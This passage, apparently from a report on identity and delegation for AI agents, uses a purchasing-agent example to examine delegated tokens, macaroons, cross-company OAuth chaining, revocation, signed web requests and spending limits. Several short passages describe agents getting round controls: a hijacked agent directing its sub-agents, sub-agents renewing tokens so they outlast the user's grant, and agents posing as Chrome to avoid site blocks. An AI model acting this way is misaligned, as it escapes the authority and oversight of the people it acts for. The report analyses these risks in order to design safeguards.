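This limits each agent separately, but not all of them together. The purchasing agent could start ten sub-agents and give each a $5,000 limit. None of the ten grants would be wider than Maya's, yet the agents could spend $50,000 in total. The company therefore needs a shared budget that every purchase reduces. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps budgets and a history for a whole session. Its guarantee assumes that it processes requests one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could check the balance at the same moment, find $5,000 and both spend it.

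### Tokens that any holder can narrow

With token exchange, a server enforces the narrowing of permissions. Some tokens enforce it with cryptography instead, so an agent can restrict its own token and pass it on without contacting a server. The best-known example is macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014.

Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short signature. Anyone who has the key can compute the signature, but nobody can practically work backwards from the signature to the key. Each restriction produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

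```
signature 0 = HMAC(secret key,  token number and Maya's grant)
signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "read catalogues and request quotes only")
signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "supplier 88's catalogue only")
```

The purchasing agent starts with signature 0. It adds the first restriction, computes signature 1 and gives `price-compare` the text and signature 1, but not signature 0. `price-compare` adds the supplier restriction and passes on signature 2. When `translate-3` requests the catalogue, the catalogue system uses the secret key to recompute all three signatures and then checks that the request meets every restriction.

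If `translate-3` deletes the words "supplier 88's catalogue only", the remaining text needs signature 1, which `translate-3` has never had and can't derive from signature 2. `translate-3` can add another restriction, but this would only reduce what it may do.

Every system that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, and anyone who has that key can make new tokens with no restrictions. This may be acceptable for one catalogue system but is risky for 50 services. Biscuit, a later open-source design, avoids the problem by using pairs of public and private keys. The company's server signs the original permissions together with a new public key and gives the purchasing agent the matching private key. To add a restriction, the purchasing agent uses that private key to sign the restriction together with another new public key, then passes the token to `price-compare` with only the newest private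 key. `price-compare` can add its own restriction but can't remove the earlier one. Any service with the server's public key can check the whole token but can't create one.

Neither design forces an agent to narrow the authority it passes on. The purchasing agent could give `price-compare` its token unchanged, and every signature would still be valid. Choosing the restrictions is a separate problem, and some researchers use a model for it. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which selects permissions based on the meaning of the task and then puts them in macaroons. If CAPMAS mistakenly gives a translation agent permission to place orders, the macaroon will be just as valid as one with the right permissions.

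When agents restrict tokens without contacting a server, they also leave no central record. The company's server may have a record of the token it gave to the purchasing agent but none of the two grants that followed. A plain macaroon does not show who added each restriction. The design therefore poorly suits an organisation that has promised to record every grant, unless its agents report each restriction to a log.

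### Whether agents may pass authority on

Macaroons also seem to conflict with advice from Singapore's IMDA that agents generally should not be able to transfer their authority. Read literally, this advice would stop the purchasing agent from giving `price-compare` any authority. Yet IMDA expects agents to start other agents and allows one agent to supervise another.

The two are consistent if non-transferable means that an agent may not hand over its own credential. `price-compare` would get a new grant in its own name from the company's server and could not use the purchasing agent's token. Another Singapore document points towards this reading. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an October 2025 addendum from the country's Cyber Security Agency prohibits agents from delegating privileges to each other unless explicitly authorised.

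A fresh grant is a safeguard only if something other than the purchasing agent decides whether to issue it. If the server approves every request, the purchasing agent still chooses who gets Maya's authority. The server should instead apply rules that a person wrote in advance. The registry entry for `purchasing-17` lets it start only price-comparison agents, so the server can approve `price-compare` and refuse an invoice agent. `price-compare` needs a similar entry before it can call `translate-3`. The server can also name the next permitted agent in each token's `may_act` field.

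The company can then record each grant with the number of the one above it:

| Grant number | Agent | Depends on | Basis for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | `purchasing-17` | Maya's own authority | Maya clicked "Allow" |
| 4102 | `price-compare` | 4101 | Registry rule: price comparison |
| 4103 | `translate-3` | 4102 | Registry rule: translation of catalogues |

IMDA's identity advice leaves open who makes the sub-agent's grant. In this arrangement, the company's server makes it, under a rule with a named author and within the limits of Maya's authority. The purchasing agent's 20 daily tasks, with a dozen sub-agents each, would require 240 grants a day, a trivial load for a login server. Macaroons and Biscuit become more attractive when agents work offline or start sub-agents by the million.

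Fresh grants do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing the sub-agents it is allowed to start. A hijacked purchasing agent could start `price-compare`, as the rules allow, and tell it to recommend the barred supplier. The three grants would look normal because they record permissions, not instructions.

### Services that describe permissions differently

A server has to compare a grant with the one before it to tell whether it is narrower. This is easy when both use the label `catalogue:read`. But the translation department's system might call its permission `docs.view`, which covers catalogues, contracts and everything else in the document store. If an administrator treats the two labels as equivalent, `translate-3` gains access to supplier contracts that Maya is not allowed to see.

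According to Otsuka and colleagues, a main reason attenuation is hard to enforce is that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software can't reliably reject a grant that widens them. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard for carrying the details of one job through a company's internal systems, offers a partial answer. It requires the issuing server to check that the new token allows no more than the old one, and to reject the request if it can't determine what the old one allowed. Rejecting the request is the safe default, but someone still has to write the table that relates `docs.view` to `catalogue:read`.

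One company can maintain such a table, but this becomes much harder when companies exchange agents' requests. If 50 firms all trade with one another and each pair needs its own table, they will need 1,225 tables (50 × 49 ÷ 2).

Macaroons and Biscuit reduce the difficulty because a service checks the request against each restriction in turn instead of comparing two grants. However, the service must still be able to interpret each restriction, and it should refuse any token containing one it does not recognise. For example, a supplier's server that was not programmed to interpret "third-floor budget" would have to reject the agent's request.

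### Chains that cross companies

An agent at another company isn't always part of the chain. When the supplier's ordering agent accepts Maya's order, it acts for the supplier, so her authority ends there. But `price-compare` may need to read the discount prices for Maya's company on the supplier's server. It then acts for Maya on another company's system, and the supplier needs to know whose authority `price-compare` has.

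Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set out a procedure for this:

1. `price-compare` finds the address of the supplier's authorisation server.
2. It presents its token to its own company's server and asks for a grant that the supplier's server will accept.
3. The company's server applies its policy and signs a grant addressed to the supplier's server. In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
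4. `price-compare` presents the grant to the supplier's server.
5. The supplier's server checks the signature with the company's public key and issues an access token of its own.
6. `price-compare` uses that token to read the prices.

The agent therefore gets a new grant when it moves from one company's systems to the other's, as it did inside the company. The two companies must already trust each other's keys, and the supplier's server must refuse the request if it can't identify the person. If the supplier's system then asks a warehouse company about stock on Maya's behalf, those two companies repeat the procedure.

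Information can disappear at each border because both servers may add, change or remove details. There are good reasons for this, since Maya may be `maya@mayas-company.example` at home and customer 4471 at the supplier. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also describe a bank that tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the account type. The servers don't have to pass on the list of services that handled the request earlier, so Maya's company might remove the names of its internal agents, and the supplier might replace Maya with "a business customer" before contacting the warehouse. The warehouse would then have a valid token but couldn't tell from it that Maya or `price-compare` was involved.

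The draft also doesn't define how to write the details that do cross. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say that both sides must agree on what these details mean, so the vocabulary problem recurs here and is harder to solve. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms assume a single organisation and only a few steps, so they cannot adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents repeatedly pass between companies.

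### Cancelling authority along a chain

Suppose Maya cancels the chair order while all three agents are at work. The company's server can mark grant 4101 as cancelled and refuse new tokens for 4102 and 4103, which depend on it. *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) adopts the same rule, under which cancelling one step invalidates every later one, but it does not define how to notify the services that need to know.

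Without a way to revoke them, tokens already issued keep working until they expire, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves without asking the server that issued it. A sub-agent that takes 10 actions a minute can take 600 more if its token has an hour left, or 50 if it has five minutes left. A dozen such sub-agents can take 7,200 more actions in an hour, or 600 in five minutes.

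Short lifetimes help only if sub-agents can't extend them. The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues lets a transaction token outlive the token behind it, and lets a server replace a transaction token with one that lasts longer, if the company's policy allows it. Suppose Maya's token expires at 14:55. At 14:54, a sub-agent uses it to get a five-minute token, which it replaces at 14:58 and again at 15:02. The sub-agent now has authority until 15:07, although nobody has renewed Maya's grant. The draft advises servers to limit the number of replacements. It would be safer for the company to prevent any token in the chain from outlasting Maya's.

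For actions that cost money, even five minutes may be too long. The order system could check with the authorisation server that the grant is still valid before accepting each order. Alternatively, the server could use the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard that Otsuka and colleagues describe, to notify every subscribed service as soon as it withdraws access. The catalogue system could subscribe easily, but a supplier might have no reason to.

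Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise against issuing refresh tokens across companies, though they do not forbid it. These tokens let a program obtain new access tokens without starting again. If the supplier's server gave one to `price-compare`, the sub-agent could keep reading the supplier's prices after Maya had logged out or lost her access.

Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can keep running after the agent above it changes its plan. If Maya decides to buy stools instead of chairs, the purchasing agent may start new sub-agents without stopping the old ones, which continue to send her chair budget to suppliers. The program that runs the purchasing agent should cancel a sub-agent's grant whenever the purchasing agent abandons that sub-agent's task.

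Cancelling too much is also a risk. `translate-3` may be working for Maya and her director at the same time, so switching it off to cancel Maya's job would also stop the director's. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, represents grants as a graph and cancels individual links. The agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authority remains. The catalogue system should still check which path each request uses, or `translate-3` could finish Maya's cancelled job with the director's authority.

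### Can anyone prove who authorised the last step?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that, because of these problems, systems of several agents will remain "fundamentally unaccountable" until every step of delegation carries proof. When one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, they say the question of who authorised the final action "has no answer in any production system". OAuth handles one step well, but beyond that they find no widely used token that carries a verifiable chain and no way to compare permissions at each step. Logs from different companies may not match or even use compatible formats, and an agent with a copied credential could pose as another agent anywhere in the chain. Otsuka and colleagues also cite Gravitee's finding that only 24.4% of organisations have full visibility into communication between their agents.

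Inside one company, authority can be traced through a chain of sub-agents. Maya's company could show the auditor the server's record of each exchange, grants 4101 to 4103, and a signed token that names Maya and all three agents. If `translate-3` also signed its request to the catalogue system, the auditor could connect a specific action to Maya three steps away. The components exist, and Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, related IETF standards and OAuth together in production.

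But this evidence, like a consent record, depends on trusting the company's server. A supplier in a dispute with Maya's company would have good reason to doubt records the company signed itself. Otsuka and colleagues want each agent to sign a commitment both to the party that gave it authority and to the agent it passes authority to. Anyone could then check the chain without relying on a single server. As they note, no such protocol was in production when they published their report in April 2026.

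Standards work has moved quickly since then. In June, the IETF's OAuth working group explicitly added agents that act for users to its remit, according to the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). IETF minutes from a meeting that month (2026) record 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation, and one participant said there was too much for one person to read.

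Two of the proposals directly address the missing proof. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a verifiable list of every grant to the token. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would link the user's intent, the grants and the resulting actions, because current logs often show only isolated events. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) is a simpler proposal. In its April IETF draft, two extra fields identify the agent that is acting and the person or system that set it to work.

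IETF drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. A lapsed draft may return, so expiry does not mean that the IETF rejected it. By early December 2026, the main proposals stood as follows:

| Proposal | What it adds to a chain | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | A fresh grant at each company's border | Approved and waiting for final editing in August |
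| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Fixed details of one job, within one company | Agreed by the working group; due to go for approval in December |
| Agent authentication (Kasselman and colleagues) | Guidance on combining existing standards | Adopted by a working group and continued under a new name from September |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Rules for preserving and checking the list of agents | Individual draft; June version expires on 17 December |
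| Chain delegation (Liu and colleagues) | A verifiable list of grants | Individual draft; March version expired on 18 September |
| Delegation audits (Kuehlewind and Birkholz) | Links between intent, grants and actions | May version expired on 19 November |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | Separate fields for the agent and whoever set it to work | Individual draft; May version expired on 23 November |

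The proposals closest to approval do the least to prove which agents were in a chain. Identity chaining already has "many implementations", according to the IETF, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server. This is progress on getting a request from one company to another, but each server along the way can still remove the agents' names.

Transaction tokens have a different gap, because the agents in one job normally pass the same token along unchanged. The token names the program that requested it but not every agent that used it. Its transaction number still lets an auditor find all the log entries for Maya's order. A server that issues a replacement token must preserve the list of programs that requested the earlier ones, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues don't specify how in the draft. They forbid companies to log complete tokens, because a thief could reuse them.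 A log may contain the token's contents without the signature, or a hash to compare with the issuing server's records. Either would help an auditor reconstruct the chain, but the log entry alone would not prove it.

The agent authentication draft does not fill these gaps either, because Kasselman and colleagues set out to apply existing standards rather than define new protocols. According to the IETF (2026) minutes of a June meeting, one supporter of the work said it felt more like a "shopping list of standards", and another asked the group to make sure it covered chains of several agents.

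Otsuka and colleagues' claim therefore still holds for chains that cross companies. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* reached the same conclusion in July, listing the lack of a standard, portable record of delegation among the gaps it was meant to fill. Designing the missing token format looks like ordinary engineering, since Biscuit already has most of the necessary cryptography and several drafts describe what to record. Getting companies to keep the record intact may be harder, because a better token would not remove the supplier's commercial reasons to hide its customers from the warehouse.

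## Showing an agent's identity to outsiders

Companies that pass authority to one another can exchange keys first, but most of the websites that `price-compare` visits have never dealt with Maya's company. Suppose a fault makes the agent request the same price list from a small furniture shop 400 times an hour. In its log, the shop would see whatever name the agent gave and an internet address that belongs to Amazon. The agent's internal certificate would not help, because the shop has neither the key to check it nor access to the registry that describes the agent.

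The shop needs proof that the agent's identifier is genuine, someone to contact, and a way to have the agent stopped. It can block the agent from its own site, but the agent may move on to another shop. Only Maya's company, or whoever runs the agent for the company, can switch it off.

### IDs for individual instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI systems carry IDs for outsiders to read. It compares these IDs to aircraft tail numbers, which people can use to look up an aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Each ID would refer to one instance, roughly one user's chat session with one system, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked only one. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as system documentation, past incidents, and links to any instances that started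 this one or that it started.

In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent that recommends things such as films or products to its user sends its ID to every service it uses. It malfunctions and floods several of them with faulty requests. Each service reports the ID to the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent. The deployer sees several complaints about the same instance and shuts it down. Without a shared ID, each service could cancel the agent's access key, but the agent could still send faulty requests to the others. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on the deployer reading the complaints.

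In another scenario, a user's agent starts sub-agents that make scam phone calls. Investigators follow links between the IDs from a sub-agent to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues think this would mainly save time, since the police could often trace internet addresses instead.

An outsider must also be able to trust the ID. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures let the outsider detect a forgery. The deployer must also cryptographically link the ID to each message the agent sends, so that the outsider can detect a genuine ID attached to the wrong agent.

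Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials of agent IDs, mainly for agents that make large payments or contact people. They wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with a lower limit on requests. The schemes companies have built since then mostly identify an agent's operator or hosting platform rather than a single instance.

### Signed web requests

Websites have traditionally recognised visiting programs by their internet addresses and by the user-agent string, a name that a program sends with each request. Anyone can copy the string, and cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that adds a signature to each request. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, proposed it in May 2025. For `price-compare`, it would work like this:

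1. Maya's company creates a private key and a public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed location on a domain it controls, such as `agents.mayas-company.example`.
2. The program that runs `price-compare` signs each request with the private key and includes the domain and an expiry time.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature.
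4. The shop can then log, slow down or block everything signed under that domain.

Maya's company vouches for its own agent, and the shop learns only that the two are linked. The current draft of the protocol, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), states that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". The signature also does not show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. The shop can use the domain to start looking for a contact. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let signers publish details such as their purpose and how many requests to expect, but the signers write these details themselves.

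An operator can abandon a domain that gets a bad reputation and start another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest programs that want sites to recognise them.

A signature may cover only the site's name, not the page or the content of the request. Someone who intercepts such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute. If someone steals the private key, Maya's company can remove the matching key from its domain, but sites will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their stored copies of the public key.

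Companies began using the protocol well before an IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents both sign their requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests but advises websites to keep checking addresses by default. Meta's Muse agent started signing requests around 12 October without an announcement, and few of its requests were signed by the end of that month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

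People often rent an agent from a platform, and the platform may sign for it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents" in which the hosting platform signs, Cloudflare checks the signature, and the agent has to comply with Cloudflare's policy. If Maya and 10,000 strangers use the same platform, the shop may see one signer for all of them. Blocking that signer because of one faulty agent would turn away 10,000 other potential customers. Amazon signs with a single key for its whole service but plans to offer keys for individual customers.

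### Agent cards

When two agents communicate directly, they may use A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. An agent that offers a service publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, skills, web address and accepted login methods. The card can also name the organisation behind the agent. The publisher can sign the card, but the protocol does not require a signature.

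The publisher vouches for everything on the card. A signature shows that the holder of a certain key wrote the card and that nobody has changed it since, but the contents may still be false. A fraudulent ordering agent could describe itself as a manufacturer's official dealer and sign that description. Maya's agent would need to know from another source which key belongs to the manufacturer.

The card also identifies only one side of the conversation. Maya's agent can read the card of the supplier's ordering agent before contacting it, but the supplier gets no card in return and has to identify Maya's agent through an ordinary login, such as an OAuth token.

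At the end of 2025, only six of the 30 widely used agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supported A2A, and all six were platforms for businesses.

### Identity in payments

A shop has more reason to check an agent when it is about to accept money than when it is only displaying a catalogue. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Under Visa's protocol, Visa vets agents and a shop checks an agent's signature against keys that Visa lists, so the shop relies on Visa's judgement instead of on whoever controls a domain. Rijo reports that the technology has since handled the first agent-initiated card payment in the Netherlands, which suggests that real use is at an early stage.

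Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records of the user's instruction and the specific purchase as evidence that Maya wanted the chairs. Most of the vouching comes from the user, and it concerns the purchase rather than the agent's character. Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting companies, but a company's support does not mean its customers use the protocol.

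A recognised agent may still lack authority for a particular payment. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor has lost authority, or for a transaction that differs from the one a person approved. They propose a single-use credential for each exact transaction. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the problem is real. For example, Visa could correctly recognise Maya's agent an hour after her company had cut her spending limit.

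The schemes meet the furniture shop's needs to different degrees:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Whom the shop can contact | What the shop can do about a faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | The deployer | The deployer | Report one instance and ask the deployer to shut it down |
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the domain, or the hosting platform | The domain's owner, if the shop can find contact details | Block the domain and complain to its owner |
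| A2A card | The card's publisher | The organisation on the card, if there is one | Refuse to deal with the agent |
| Visa's protocol | Visa | The shop's payment provider | Decline the order and ask for Visa to review the agent |
| AP2 | Mainly the user | The shop's payment provider | Decline the order or dispute the payment |

None of the schemes in use lets the shop stop the agent directly. This is sensible, because a shop with that power could shut down a competitor's agent, but it means the shop has to rely on the operator to answer complaints.

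### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for disclosing that they were AI. The researchers relied mainly on public documents and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose it anyway. The developers of seven agents published both a stable user-agent string and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six agents used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Of the 30, only the ChatGPT agent signed its requests, although Google and Meta have since begun to sign some of theirs.

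Some operators leave out the identifier on purpose. The company behind Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet agent did not identify itself. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective because some agents don't take part. That is true if a website wants to detect every agent, but a signature can still protect an honest operator from impostors who use its name, even if other operators never sign.

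An agent may also use a website's content without ever visiting the site. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers planted unique markers on websites and looked for them in chatbots' answers. Some chatbots fetched pages under generic names, and many seemed to get the text from search engines instead of visiting the sites.

### The price of an honest name

Operators have a practical reason to stay anonymous. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular websites in October 2026 with requests that differed only in the user-agent string. All the sites had accepted the same request with Chrome's user-agent string.

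| Name in the request | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data | 26.2% |

The requests did not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the sites had reason to suspect an impostor. To test whether this explained the refusals, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real page-fetching service to request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation. The service received 77% of the pages and itself declined another 14%, for example because of a site's published rules. The sites blocked only 2%.

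Sites thus seem to object mainly to names they can't verify, and Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests as the remedy. Their experiment supports this remedy only indirectly, because Anthropic's service sent its requests from a published range of addresses, which most small operators don't have. The researchers did not test whether a signature from an unknown domain would work equally well.

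An operator who cannot prove its agent's identity gets better access by lying about it. On a subset of the sites, 61% of refusals disappeared when the same program called itself Chrome, and 69% disappeared when it did so from a home connection. Slides from an IETF meeting describe agents as "guilty by association" because security systems associate automation with abuse. The slides present identification as a solution, but it works only if sites treat identified agents better than disguised ones.

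Websites can also use the name to show an agent different content. One major news publisher responded to every request with an AI name by sending a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which it did not show to browsers. Chen and colleagues found this practice on very few sites. But a supplier that recognised Maya's agent could similarly show it different descriptions of chairs, and Maya would see only the agent's summary.

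### Too many issuers

A shop may not recognise the issuer of an agent's credential, even if the credential is genuine. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, compares its signed identity to a passport, which is useful only where someone accepts it. Cloudflare might accept a valid signature that a shop using another security company doesn't recognise. The same agent may also need Visa's approval to pay with one card and Mastercard's to pay with another.

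Even a single protocol can have incompatible versions. Meunier and Major changed the format in which a request states its signer's address, but some programs still use the old one. Websites are allowed but not required to accept the old format, so one website could accept a signature that another rejects.

Some of this will probably improve as the standards settle, but a shared format would not determine which issuers to trust. A shop that accepts credentials from every issuer learns little about an agent, since a fraudster can become an issuer. If it accepts only three issuers, it will turn away honest agents with credentials from others.

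### Approved agents only

Critics fear that these lists of trusted agents will come to determine which agents can use the web. Any operator can sign requests without permission, but Agent Community objects that wide acceptance depends on Cloudflare's programme. To join, operators must apply, meet its policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. The traffic requirement favours a large company over, for example, a student whose agent runs twice a week.

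Chen and colleagues' measurements support part of this concern. Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. For agents that fetch pages at a user's request, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose published rules for bots did not forbid them. Reading the rules therefore isn't enough to tell which sites will admit an agent. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) objects more generally that whoever controls admission can apply the rules in secret. Kroehl proposes that participants publish enough data for anyone to check whether the operator controlling admission followed its own rules. Kroehl's company runs a trust service of this kind, but a published list of refusals and reasons would be useful even without that service.

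The web is still largely open to unapproved agents. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown research bot only 0.9% of the time, compared with 27% for the request using the name ChatGPT-User. For now, sites mainly penalize agents that use a familiar name without proving it is theirs. The penalty could spread to other unsigned agents if most honest agents start signing and websites begin to treat a missing signature as suspicious. Meunier and Major warn against that inference, but each website makes its own decision.

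Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of certificates to websites, so that people who run their own agents can easily get an ID. Agents may also be able to gain access by paying. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026 in which identity is optional.

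### Tracking users through their agents

If Maya's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, website operators can combine their records and learn what her company is buying. The risk is greater for a personal agent, which might visit the websites of a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a job board. Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking with cookies. They also warn that companies could rank users by their agents' histories, and that governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an ID.

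Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to a particular person. A large platform can easily follow this advice because thousands of people share its key. Someone who runs an agent on their own domain cannot, because the domain has only one user and identifies that person at every site the agent visits. Small operators could avoid the gatekeepers this way, but they would lose their privacy.

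Websites want to know more about users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents the loss of information about the person behind an agent as a central problem. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare now offers websites a "Hashed User ID" that lets them act against one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

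How much privacy such an identifier preserves depends on how the operator creates it. A plain hash of Maya's email address would be a poor choice, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and find hers. It would also be the same at every site. The operator could instead use HMAC, the keyed function behind macaroons, and include the site's name:

```
pseudonym = HMAC(operator's secret key, Maya's account + "furniture-shop.example")
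```

The furniture shop would see the same pseudonym each time Maya's agent visited, so it could block her without blocking other users. Another shop would see a different pseudonym, and the two shops could not link them. If a court ordered the operator to identify the user, the operator could recompute the pseudonym for each account until it found Maya's. This scheme gives the shop most of what it needs without revealing her name. It does not protect her from the operator, which can identify the user behind any pseudonym at any time. The operator should therefore require a legal order or evidence of serious harm before identifying a user, and keep a record of each disclosure.

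Sometimes a website needs to know one fact about a customer but not who the customer is. Suppose a wholesaler sells only to registered businesses. An issuer could combine each fact about Maya's company with a random number, hash the result, and sign the list of hashes. Her agent would reveal only "registered business: yes" and its random number. The wholesaler would hash them together and look for the result in the signed list, while the other facts stayed hidden. The agent would need a newly signed list for each site, because two wholesalers could otherwise recognise the same signature. The wholesaler would also have to trust the issuer, which brings back the question of who gets onto the approved list.

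*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit request rates without linking requests to a particular sender. This would suit an agent that only reads catalogues, since the shop could stop the 400 requests an hour without learning who sent them. It would be a poor choice for an agent that places orders or telephones people, because anyone it harmed would have nobody to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should link to information that identifies the user. A reasonable rule would be to let agents read anonymously but require a pseudonym, which the operator can link to a real identity, before they spend money or contact strangers.

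## Tracing an incident back to a person

On 30 November 2026, the finance director at Maya's company finds $48,000 of new desks in the monthly accounts and can't remember anyone approving that much. The company follows all the interim practices, so its auditor should be able to trace the purchase to a person.

### Twelve orders for desks

Several teams were moving to the fourth floor that month. On 9 November, Maya told `purchasing-17` to order desks for every team on the facilities department's moving calendar, and she approved a grant that allowed up to $5,000 per order. She knew of three teams. Facilities staff then added nine more, unaware that an agent was reading the calendar. The next day, the agent placed 12 orders of $4,000, one for each team. The order system logged them like this:

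```
task    order  time   agent          certificate  for   grant  amount  limit check
T-3307  8801   09:04  purchasing-17  c41f         Maya  5210   $4,000  pass (max $5,000)
T-3307  8802   09:31  purchasing-17  7ab2         Maya  5210   $4,000  pass (max $5,000)
        (nine similar entries)
T-3307  8812   15:47  purchasing-17  e09b         Maya  5210   $4,000  pass (max $5,000)
```

The auditor starts with the last order and works back from it:

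| Question | Where the auditor looks | Answer for order 8812 |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential acted? | Order log | Certificate `e09b` |
| Which agent held it? | SPIRE server's audit log | `purchasing-17` |
| Which grant covered the order? | Grant record 5210 | Furniture from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 per order, until 20 November |
| Who made the grant? | The same record, and Maya's own limit on that date | Maya, who could approve purchases of up to $5,000 |
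| Who was the supervisor? | Registry entry for that date | The head of procurement, who approved the order at 15:46 |

Tracing the other 11 orders gives the same answers. The record is complete and every order was within the rules, but the $48,000 total does not appear in it. The auditor can name the people who contributed to that total but can't find anyone who chose it. Maya set a limit for each order, facilities staff edited a calendar, and the head of procurement approved $4,000 twelve times on a screen that showed one order at a time. A single order for $48,000 would have gone to Maya's director.

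The log also can't show whether this was an accident. If Maya had wanted to avoid asking her director, she could have split one large purchase into 12 small ones and left the same entries.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) calls this failure a "Cumulative Sum Violation". In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day, and each passes the check, but they total $270. The paper argues that checking each purchase more accurately would not help, because each check covers only one purchase and not the day's total. Banking rules already address a deliberate version, in which a customer splits a large transaction into small ones to stay below a threshold.

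### A limit on the total

The remedy is a second check that adds up what the agent has already spent. The Provable Authority protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues published in September 2026, shows how this could work. In their example, a finance director lets a procurement agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. Each payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact payment, including the payee, account and amount, and the system computes a hash of those details.
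2. The system checks the proposal against the agent's current grant and the company's other rules.
3. It reserves the amount from what remains of the monthly limit, or refuses if too little remains.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. The payment system computes the hash again from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and pays.
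6. The system records the outcome.

With these limits, Maya's agent could have placed six orders, totaling $24,000. The seventh would have brought the total to $28,000, so the system would have refused it or sent it to someone authorized to approve it. The approval would cover only the seventh order and leave the monthly limit unchanged, so the eighth would need approval too.

The reservation in step 3 stops two copies of an agent from spending the same money, because the protocol handles reservations one at a time. If the connection drops just after the agent submits a payment, the protocol also requires the system to find out whether the payment went through before trying again. Otherwise, the company could buy the same desks twice.

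A monthly limit would let the auditor identify and question the person who decided that the agent could spend up to $25,000 without asking, but it would not show that anyone chose to spend $24,000 on desks. Blackburn and colleagues keep every version of a grant and add changes as new linked entries, so the auditor could also see which limit applied on 10 November.

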